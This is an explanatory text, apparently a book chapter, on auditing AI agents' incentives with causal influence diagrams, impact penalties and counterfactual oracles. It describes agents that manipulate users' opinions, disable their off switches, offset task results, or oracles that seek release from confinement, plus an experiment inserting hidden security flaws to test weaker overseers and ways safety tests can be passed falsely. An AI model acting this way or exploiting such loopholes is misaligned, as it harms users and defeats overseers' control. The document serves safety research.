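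Testing variables one at a time can miss an incentive when any one of them is enough to produce the agent's gain. Suppose the provocative post made every user both angry and extreme, the neutral post did neither, and users clicked 5 times if they were angry or extreme and 2 times otherwise. If only a user's anger or only their extreme opinion were undone, they would still click 5 times because of the other. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on either variable alone, though it gains 3 clicks through the two together. Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets of variables, which resolves this case if the auditor tests anger and opinion as a set.

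### Reading incentives from a diagram

Calculating a nested counterfactual requires the model's equations, but a causal influence diagram alone is sometimes enough to determine whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues show that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations consistent with the diagram produces the incentive.

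In version A, the path Post → Opinion → Clicks meets the criterion. In version B, there is no arrow from opinion to clicks, so the diagram rules out an incentive on opinion. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the test results, so the diagram allows an incentive on both. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness, so there can be no incentive on it.

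The first half of the proof shows that there can be no incentive without a path from the decision through X to utility. If no path runs from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so setting it to the value it would have had after another decision changes nothing. If no path runs from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal for every setting of the background variables, so their averages are equal too.

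The second half shows that a path always makes an incentive possible. For any diagram with such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had after decision 0, the later variables on the path would copy that 0 and utility would be 0 instead of 1, so there is an incentive on X.

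This second half means that no test using only the diagram could rule out more incentives than this one does. But the constructed example is artificial, and a real system's equations may be quite different. For example, the published recommender diagram has arrows to clicks from both posts and opinions, so it admits an incentive on opinion, even though there is none with version B's equations.

A path also does not show how strong an incentive is. If extreme users in version A clicked 2.01 times instead of 5, the recommender would gain only 0.005 clicks per user through opinion, but the diagram would look the same. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one, and suggests that a proof might show that it usually is. In the recommender diagram with both arrows, the incentive disappears only if moderate and extreme users click exactly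 equally often after the provocative post, which is unlikely in real data, or because of ties between policies. The criterion is therefore most useful when it rules an incentive out. When it does not, an auditor still has to estimate how much the agent gains.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to compare two methods of training an agent that acts over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so there are paths to utility through all later states and rewards. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. The paper proves that a MONA agent choosing an action has no control incentive on later rewards or on any state after the next one. The theorem also states that the agent has an incentive on the immediate state, reward and approval. The criterion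 establishes only that the diagram admits such an incentive, but a safety argument needs only the proof that the incentives on later states and rewards are absent.

That result depends on the diagram being correct, and data may not be enough to check this. Everitt and colleagues describe a decision D, either 0 or 1, and a variable W that always equals D. The agent has an incentive on W if its utility is W + D, but not if its utility is 2D. Any given policy produces the same data in both cases. A log of posts, opinions and clicks could distinguish versions A and B because users reacted differently to the same post. Here W never varies independently of D, so only an intervention on W would reveal the difference.

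### The Q-learner and the boundary of the agent

Even someone who knows exactly how a system works can draw it in more than one way. Carey's thesis illustrates this with an example about Q-learning, credited to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a system estimates the expected reward of each action in each state, called its Q-value, then picks the action with the highest Q-value.

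The natural diagram treats the whole system as the agent and the reward as its utility. The agent's action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. Another diagram of the same physical system treats only the component that picks the action with the highest Q-value as the agent, and the Q-value as its utility. The Q-value depends on the current state and the chosen action, so the next state no longer lies on a path to utility and the incentive on it disappears.

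A version A recommender trained by Q-learning would store two numbers, 2.3 for the neutral post and 3.8 for the provocative one. In the first diagram, opinion lies on the path from post to clicks, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. In the second, the recommender compares the two stored numbers and receives the larger. It has no incentive on opinion there, because the stored number for the provocative post would still be 3.8 if a user's opinion stayed moderate. Yet that number is 3.8 instead of 2.3 only because past users became extreme and clicked more. The system still depends on radicalizing people, but the second diagram does not show this because the dependence is contained in the stored numbers.

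Carey describes the effect on the next state in the second diagram as a mere side effect, but notes that a harmful influence could still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. This makes the ambiguity dangerous in a safety test. A manipulative system could pass if a developer drew the agent narrowly, perhaps without realizing it, even though every step of the analysis would be correct for the diagram chosen.

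### A test for agents

One response is to identify the agent by experiment instead of letting whoever draws the diagram choose it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set them differently if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

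To make this testable, they add a second variable for each variable in the model, called its mechanism, which is the rule by which the original variable depends on its causes. They then change one mechanism, hold all but one of the others fixed, and check whether that one responds, repeating this for each pair. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts because of the variable's later effects.

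A simple example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right to look for cheese. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse that knew this would go left, so its choice of direction is a decision. The mouse would also adapt if the ice became so slippery that it usually went the wrong way. But it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it found cheese, which shows that it values its position only as a means to the cheese.

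The same test distinguishes the two recommenders. Suppose users changed so that the neutral post made 60% of them extreme and the provocative post only 10%. In version A, a Q-learner retrained on the new users would learn values of 3.8 for the neutral post and 2.3 for the provocative one, and switch to the neutral post. In version B, the retrained Q-learner would keep showing the provocative post. The version A recommender adapts to how posts change opinions, regardless of which diagram represents it.

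The test works only if the experimenter retrains the system, because a recommender with fixed Q-values would keep showing the provocative post in both versions. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. By their definition, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They make the same point about a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. A safety test should therefore usually treat training as part of the agent.

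### The reply to Christiano and its limits

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a related objection that Christiano raised in 2019 about actor-critic systems. In these systems, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose one. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, even though the system as a whole is trying to influence both.

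Their procedure instead identifies two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate. The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent, so it does not apply to this diagram and no longer gives false reassurance. Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic. Its single agent takes an action that affects the state and, through the state, the reward, and the agent again has the expected incentive on both the state and the reward.

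This reply explains what went wrong. The two-agent diagram could not be used to determine whether an incentive exists, because no one had yet defined a multi-agent incentive that would capture the joint influence of actor and critic. The coarser diagram makes this possible, but choosing it still requires the modeler's judgment.

The paper also provides a check for ordinary diagrams, which can be trusted when no mechanism except the agent's own policy responds to other mechanisms. Christiano's narrow diagram of the Q-learner fails this check because the agent's utility in it is the stored Q-value, and the rule that assigns Q-values changes whenever users start reacting differently to posts.

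The check also exposes a weakness in a proposed safety measure. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts instead of actual clicks, so that changing a user's opinion would not increase its reward. In their diagram, no path runs through the user's changed opinion to the predicted clicks. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train such a model on past clicks. Its predictions then depend on how earlier users' opinions changed, and the recommender adapts to that dependence. In version A, a model trained on average past clicks would predict 2.3 for the neutral post and 3.8 for the provocative one, the same numbers the Q-learner stored. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what users would click with their original opinions, but the diagram does not show whether the model does so.

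One limit of finding agents by experiment is that the results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true utility is missing from the model, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities. An experimenter who recorded posts and opinions in version A but left out clicks would conclude that the recommender values extreme opinions for their own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and Carey adds that the results depend on which variables count as mechanisms and which as ordinary parts of the world.

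The guarantee that the procedure finds the right diagram also depends on two demanding assumptions, that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can replace the rule governing any variable with any other rule. Replacing rules this way may be feasible in a software simulation, but nobody can reprogram how real people react to posts. For real systems, the method therefore often has to be a thought experiment, and its outcome depends on what the modeler already believes about the system.

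Even in principle, the procedure fails in a case that matters for alignment. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that has the same utility as the human it helps, but has to learn what the human wants by watching. Because the two share a utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It therefore could not distinguish a perfectly aligned assistant from the person it assists, and an auditor could not use the resulting diagram to determine whether the assistant had an incentive to influence that person.

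## Impact measures and the choice of a baseline

The version B recommender makes half its users extreme without gaining any clicks by doing so, so it passes a test for instrumental control incentives. Impact measures address this kind of harm by penalizing an agent for how far it moves the world, or the options open in it, from a baseline. The penalty applies whether or not the agent gains, so it covers side effects, which are changes an agent causes that contribute nothing to its utility.

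Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that one agent has to cross a room and could save time by walking into a vase, while another has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette. A penalty can allow it, because the omelette earns a large reward and the shortcut through the vase earns only a small one.

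For the recommender, suppose the baseline is to show the neutral post, and the deviation is 1 if a user's opinion differs from what it would have been after that post and 0 otherwise. Under the equations given earlier, the provocative post changes half of all opinions and brings 1.5 extra clicks. The recommender will therefore show it to everyone if β is below 3 and to nobody if β is above 3. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn about this kind of jump. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a single reduction may turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm.

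### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares in which an agent moves around. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale from 0 (undesired behavior) to 1 (desired behavior), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the paper's two main deviation measures scored 0, because they took the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it.

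This behavior is called interference. A recommender could interfere with opinions in the same way. If a user joined with extreme views and would have moderated them after talking to friends, a starting-state baseline would give the recommender an incentive to keep those views extreme.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop them, and every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1. The problem with this baseline is offsetting, where the agent undoes the results of a task after collecting the reward. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline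 at every later step. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. After the agent rescues the vase, the next baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows what agents did in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with discounted relative reachability, one of the deviation measures.

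| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can disable its own off switch during the first two steps. Under the stepwise comparison, an agent that waits at the first step could still disable the switch at the second. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 unit, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with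 actually being shut down.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. Comparing rollouts from the current and baseline states shows that the vase will break only in the rollout from the current state.

### Undoing the means or undoing the result

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent the delayed effects of its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken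 vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because in that baseline it never left the house and the vase is intact.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, despite its offsetting problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that closing the door is itself offsetting, and that offsetting is only bad in some cases. Neither baseline distinguishes closing the door, which undoes something the agent did as a means to its task, from putting the vase back on the belt, which undoes the result that made the task worth doing.

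One possible fix is to keep the inaction baseline but reward the agent for every step in which its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real harm. The reward would also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and many tasks have no clear end. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead, so that the agent may undo anything except the effects of the goal it was given. This would work for a task with a distinct goal state, but they leave the general case open.

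### Doing nothing as a default

All three baselines can also fail when the default of doing nothing is harmful. An agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it stops acting at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring an agent's impact, not for judging how well the agent performs. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) likewise treat the baseline as what happens by default. They accept that the default may be bad, reasoning that the agent did not cause it.

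This leaves a loophole for whoever chooses the baseline. "Doing nothing" could mean showing the neutral post, showing an empty feed or keeping the company's existing algorithm. If the existing algorithm always shows the provocative post, a new recommender that does the same would have an impact of zero by every measure in this section, even though 60% of its users would be extreme. An auditor needs to examine the baseline before relying on the score.

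### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The other half of an impact measure is the deviation. An obvious choice is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Simply penalizing 1 − R for the baseline state fails because every irreversible change then costs the same. An agent that has already broken one vase could break a hundred more for free. In a gridworld where the agent had to move a box irreversibly, agents with this penalty took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, whichever baseline the researchers used.

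Relative reachability considers every state, and asks how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states. Pushing a box into a corner makes more states unreachable than moving it to one side, so the penalty is larger. With this measure, the agents took the longer, safer route.

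Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could obtain after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ × Penalty / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where λ sets the weight of the penalty and the division corrects for the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. The idea is that an action that harms one goal usually harms many others, so protecting random goals also tends to protect the one the designer forgot to specify. The experiments support this, at least in small gridworlds, where as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects.

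Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, and agents penalized for any change did not. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improvements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation as one of several objectives that take priority over an agent's task. One of its suggested auxiliary rewards is whether the off switch still works.

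Empowerment ignores which outcomes the agent can bring about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty for lost empowerment might not apply even though the sushi was destroyed.

### Changes that the agent could undo

Both measures are poorly suited to opinions because they score changes in the agent's options, and changing a user's opinion barely affects those options if the agent can change it back. Suppose one post reliably makes a moderate user extreme and another reliably makes an extreme user moderate. With only these two states and no discounting, each can be reached from the other, so relative reachability gives no penalty for making the user extreme. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 0.005, compared with 0.5 if the change were permanent. Attainable utility preservation,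 with one auxiliary reward for each opinion, gives a penalty of about 1% of the attainable total if the change is reversible and 51% if it is permanent.

These penalties are small because the recommender could restore the user's original opinion, whether or not it ever does. Under the undiscounted measure, a recommender that left a user with an extreme opinion for years would receive no larger a penalty than one that changed the user back the next day.

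*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method measure the agent's own options. An agent can therefore score well while taking options away from people, a problem known as bystander disempowerment. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a related loophole in which an agent penalized for gaining power could still build a second agent that it doesn't control and that has no such penalty.

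### Impact incentives

An alternative is to score the variable itself. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable when every optimal policy moves it away from its baseline value, whether or not this earns utility. Carey writes the condition as

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c

Here π is an optimal policy, π′ is the baseline policy and W is the variable. The function δ measures the distance between the values of W under π and π′, and c is a positive threshold. The condition must hold for every optimal policy, but only for at least one setting of the background variables, so one affected user is enough to satisfy it.

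The recommender's only optimal policy is to show the provocative post, and the baseline is to show the neutral one. A user with E = 0.3 is extreme after the provocative post and moderate after the neutral one, so the distance is 1. This calculation uses only the equation for opinion and the fact that the provocative post gets the most clicks. Both are the same in versions A and B, so the recommender has an impact incentive on opinion in each version. The average distance over all users is 0.5 in both.

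An impact incentive can detect the harm in version B, but it cannot show whether the recommender benefits from that harm. Like an instrumental control incentive, it can also disappear because of a tie. This could happen if the recommender had a cat video that gets 3.8 clicks and affects opinions no more than the neutral post does.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if there are directed paths from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node. W does not have to lie on the path to utility, as it does for an instrumental control incentive. Version B meets the criterion because separate arrows lead from the post to opinion and to clicks.

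In the proof, if the decision cannot affect W, then W has the same value under every policy and the distance is zero. If the decision cannot affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. When the decision has paths to both W and utility, Carey again uses a model in which variables copy the decision, so W differs between the optimal decision of 1 and a baseline decision of 0. Since this criterion covers everything downstream of the decision, it rules out far fewer variables than the criterion for instrumental control incentives.

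### Two populations with the same data

The average distance of 0.5 assumed that the provocative post never makes anyone more moderate. Experiments cannot establish this. Consider two constructed populations of users:

| | One-way population | Two-way population |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme after either post | 10% | 0% |
| Extreme only after the neutral post | 0% | 10% |
| Extreme only after the provocative post | 50% | 60% |
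| Extreme after neither post | 40% | 30% |
| **Total extreme after the neutral post** | 10% | 10% |
| **Total extreme after the provocative post** | 60% | 60% |
| **Users whose opinion depends on the post** | 50% | 70% |

No trial of the two posts could distinguish these populations, or the two models of users' resistance described earlier. The shares of users whose opinion depends on the post, 50% and 70%, are the lowest and highest that the data allow. *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* (2024) gives a similar example, in which 80% of treated people and 40% of untreated people have some outcome. The treatment might affect as few as 40% of people or as many as 80%.

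The difference can change what a penalized recommender does. Suppose β is 2.5 and the provocative post gets 1.5 extra clicks. In the one-way population, the penalty is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the recommender shows the provocative post. In the two-way population, the penalty is 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75, so it shows the neutral post instead. The designer could not learn from any amount of experimental data which behavior a correctly calculated penalty would produce. In the two-way population, the penalty also counts the 10% of users whom the provocative post makes *more* moderate. Lindner and colleagues raise the general problem that measuring the size of an impact does not show whether it is good or bad.

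Extra assumptions can narrow the range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) obtains tighter bounds on how many people a treatment harms by assuming limits on the correlation between each person's outcomes with and without the treatment. For the recommender, one might assume that people who would be extreme after one post are at least as likely as others to be extreme after the other post. The share of changed opinions would then be between 50% and 58%. The assumption is plausible, but a trial of the two posts could not test it.

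### Comparing distributions instead of people

Carey suggests avoiding the problem by comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_π(w) log₂(P_π(w) / P_π′(w))

P_π(w) is the probability that the variable has value w under the agent's policy, and P_π′(w) is its probability under the baseline. For the recommender, the measure is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.9) = 1.08 bits. The result is the same in both populations and both versions, and an ordinary experiment can supply every number in the calculation.

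Lindner and colleagues give another argument for comparing probabilities. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes the weather, so almost any action seems drastic when one history is compared with another. Comparing probabilities averages over chance events, which removes the differences that nobody could have predicted.

But comparing distributions misses effects that cancel out across people. Suppose a third post also left 10% of users with extreme opinions, but a different 10% than the neutral post does. The KL divergence between the two distributions would be zero, even though the choice of post would change the opinions of 20% of users. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the same point about product changes, which can leave many people worse off even when the average effect is zero.

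A penalty on KL divergence also does almost nothing to discourage small shifts. Suppose the recommender can show different posts to different users at random, and the penalty is 3 clicks per bit of divergence. Its best policy is then to show the provocative post to about 16% of users. As a result, 18% of all users end up extreme instead of 10%, a divergence of only 0.04 bits. A higher penalty weight would reduce the share who see the provocative post but never to zero, because the penalty for the first few users is smaller than the clicks they bring. On a platform with a billion users, a shift that is negligible in bits could still affect millions of people.

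### How a penalty creates an incentive

An impact penalty makes the agent's utility depend on the protected variable. Carey points out that this can create an instrumental control incentive on that variable, since the agent gains by keeping it close to its baseline value.

The version B recommender had no such incentive on opinion, because opinions did not affect clicks. Adding the penalty on changed opinions creates one. In the one-way population with β = 4, the recommender's best policy is to show the neutral post, for a utility of 2.3. If opinions took the values they would have had after the provocative post, half would differ from the baseline and utility would fall to 2.3 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The recommender's decision therefore affects its utility through opinion, as the definition requires. The incentive is also present when the penalty is too weak to stop the recommender from showing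 the provocative post. With β = 2 it shows that post for a utility of 2.8, and would get 3.8 if opinions stayed as they would have been after the neutral post.

As a result, a test for instrumental control incentives would rank these recommenders in the wrong order. It would pass the original version B, which leaves 60% of users extreme, and flag the version with β = 4, which leaves 10% extreme.

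The new incentive can also be harmful. With offsetting, a recommender that had changed someone's mind would gain by trying to change it back, even if good evidence had persuaded them. Carey describes a case in which designers might want this kind of active control, because politically motivated content creators are drawing users into extremism and the recommender should suppress their content. An inaction baseline would not achieve this, because the creators would have the same influence if the recommender did nothing. The designers would have to specify a fixed target for opinions, which would also give the recommender an incentive to resist changes that users made for themselves, much as the gridworld agent kept the sushi from the person waiting for it.

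### From gridworlds to overseers

Calculating attainable utilities requires a model of the environment and a set of reward functions, which are rarely available for a language-model agent. Work on side effects in such agents has mostly consisted of testing for them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to control an agent as it runs. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

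In their method, a main agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. A group of weaker models, the overseers, then scores the same actions for safety or quality. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. This is Turner and colleagues' formula with the overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities, so it no longer measures changes in the agent's options. A harmful action receives no penalty if every overseer gives it the same score as the baseline.

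The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, and adjusts λ after each step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss, between 0 and 1, measures how much harm the action did. The designer chooses the target rate of harm α and the step size η. A loss above α raises λ, which makes the system more cautious, and a loss below α lowers it. Summing these adjustments shows that the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by η times the number of steps. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that every other action has a penalty above zero. If λ rises far enough, the system always picks the baseline action, so λ cannot keep rising. The average loss therefore ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

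Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and in about half the cases they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch was the baseline. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows how many issues one would expect to solve by choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the baseline, in whatever proportion gives the same rate of flawed patches.

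| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed near or below the target, as expected from the proof. But this is weak evidence that the overseers could recognize the flaws, because the system learns after each choice whether the patch was flawed and can always fall back on the baseline. The overseers' contribution should appear as extra issues solved at a given level of risk, and that was only one or two issues out of 300.

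Results on text-based games with moral choices were more encouraging. In one game, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target reduced them from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. However, the baseline in these games was the action that a separate model judged to involve the fewest violations, so the system already had a good guide to the safest choice.

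The paper also compares the method with the original fixed penalty in a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife varies by season. In a pair of short runs, the adjustable version did less harm in the risky season (61 against 88) but more in the safe one (55 against 19), and its total harm was slightly higher. Its advantage is that it stays active when the risk is low. In the safe season, it explored almost twice as many squares as the fixed version.

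Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate, and that it needs feedback about actual harm, although they show that it tolerates some noise and delay in that feedback. The difficulty is more basic for the recommender if the loss is whether a post changed a particular user's opinion. Nobody could provide that feedback, because it would require knowing what the same user would have thought after seeing the other post.

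## Counterfactual oracles and objectives that ignore influence

An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to control the variable it is supposed to leave alone. Another approach is to score the agent as though it had no influence on the variable, so that it gains nothing by influencing it. Researchers first developed this approach for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

### An oracle and a bank run

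In this invented example, a newspaper asks an oracle every week whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank (a run), and prints the answer. If the answer is "run", a run follows with probability 0.95, because the prediction frightens depositors. If the answer is "no run", or if the newspaper prints nothing, the probability of a run is 0.10.

Suppose the oracle gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Run" would be correct with probability 0.95 and "no run" with probability 0.90, so an oracle that maximizes its expected reward answers "run". It gains 0.05 in accuracy by raising the risk of a run by 0.85. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the run, because if the run took the value it would have had after "no run", the answer "run" would be correct with probability 0.10 instead of 0.95.

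*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a system that predicts stock prices. The system might predict that a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then gets its full reward.

### Rewarding only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had an even worse case in mind. They assumed that the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement and so earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their alternative is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. Each episode has the following steps:

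1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as whether there is a run (1 if there is, 0 if not).
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random event called an erasure either happens or does not. Its probability is small.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and pays the score as the oracle's reward.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

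The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². For the bank, the expected score after an erasure is −[0.10 × (1 − o)² + 0.90 × o²], which is highest when o is 0.10.

The result is the same if the oracle can answer only "run" or "no run". With 1 point for a correct answer and erasures in 1% of episodes, answering "no run" earns 0.009 points on average and answering "run" earns 0.001. So the oracle answers "no run", the newspaper prints it, and the risk stays at 0.10.

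The answer can affect the run only if people read it, and in that case the reward does not depend on the run. The reward depends on the run only after an erasure, when the answer cannot affect it. The answer therefore never affects the reward through the run, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle also earns no reward, because the oracle has already received a reward of 0 before anyone can act on the answer.

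The design requires that the oracle be unable to influence whether an erasure happens or to manipulate the automated scoring. The correct answer must also become known when nobody has read the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure.

They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit, because investors and customers responded to the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 with the prediction unread, the network would correctly predict 6, but publishing that prediction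 would raise the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would be right after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

### Influence without an incentive

Now suppose the bank is shaky, so a run would happen with probability 0.60 if the newspaper printed nothing. The printed answers have the same effects as before. After an erasure, "run" is correct 60% of the time and "no run" 40%, so the counterfactual oracle answers "run". When the newspaper prints "run", the risk rises from 0.60 to 0.95, whereas printing "no run" would have cut it to 0.10.

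The oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the bank run. It would have given the same answer even if printing it were certain to save the bank. The extra risk is a side effect of answering a question about a world in which depositors hear nothing.

An auditor who checked the oracle's record would probably be impressed. About the shaky bank, 95% of its printed answers come true, compared with 60% of its unread ones.

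Choosing questions carefully doesn't necessarily help. For oracles whose answers people always read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not people hear an answer. The question about the original, healthy bank doesn't meet this condition, because the best answer is "no run" if nobody hears it and "run" if they do. The question about the shaky bank meets it, because "run" is best in both cases. The condition stops an oracle from making an unlikely event likely, but not from making a likely event almost certain.

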